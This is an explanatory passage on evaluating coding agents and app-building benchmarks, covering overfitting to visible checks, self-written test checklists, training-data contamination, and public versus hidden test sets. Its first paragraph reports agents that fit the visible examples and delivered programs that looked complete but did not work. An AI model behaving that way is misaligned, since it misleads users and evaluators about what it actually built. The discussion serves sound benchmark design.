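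An application can also pass the checks its builder has seen but fail on other inputs. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents and graded the results on cases that the builders had not seen. The builders tended to fit the visible examples, and some delivered programs that looked complete in the code but did not work. A benchmark can guard against this by testing each listed feature with values that the prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt's example filters a list by "South", the check can filter by "North". This takes little extra work, and the check still follows from the request.

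A model can benefit from a checklist without special training. In *From Runnable to Shippable*, Liang, Wan and colleagues had a language model derive acceptance tests from the prompt, run them in a browser during the build, and report each failure to the coding agent. With sufficiently capable models, this raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. The higher scores reflect better apps, but a weaker model in a harness that writes its own checklist can now outscore a stronger model without one. This is another reason to publish the harness with every score.

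### Public and hidden tasks

Public tasks can end up in a model's training data, so the model may have already seen the specifications, the checks, and finished apps that other models built for the same tasks. OpenAI has stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, because it no longer measures frontier coding ability. Both *Position* and the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cite OpenAI's explanation.

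Memorizing a whole app is harder than memorizing a short bug fix, and a model must still produce code that runs. But knowing the checks helps even if the model hasn't memorized the code. A model that has seen Zeeter's published workflows can learn that an overlong post must trigger a message, which the specification alone doesn't make clear.

App-Bench and UI-Bench publish all their prompts, and some benchmarks reuse tasks from others. EvoWeb uses original WebGen-Bench prompts as the first request for each of its 32 apps, so a model trained on WebGen-Bench has already seen a tenth of EvoWeb's requests.

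Keeping the tasks secret protects the score, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. The doubtful Zeeter checks, such as the undefined "Trending" order, became known because Vals AI published that example. Vals AI labels the full benchmark "Proprietary" and says it will offer access later. When it corrected or removed faulty test steps in November 2026, readers could see that the scores had changed, but not which steps had been wrong.

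The specifications are also hard to keep secret. Each time Vals AI tests a model on its maker's servers, it sends the specifications to those servers. Tran and colleagues released the complete build logs for their 16 models. If these logs include the prompts, as build logs usually do, the specifications of the test apps are already public, though the workflows that grade the apps may not be.

Replit's compromise for ViBench 2.0, which keeps only some of the products hidden, can also reveal leaks. If a new model does much better on the public products than on the hidden ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but Replit can allow for that by comparing the gap with the gap for models released before the tasks were published.

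The main drawback of hidden tasks is that they still need replacing eventually. For Vibe Code Bench, a new test set would require about 50 specifications and 470 workflows, with two product managers reviewing every line. Once the new set is ready, the maker can publish the old one so that outsiders can check the earlier scores.
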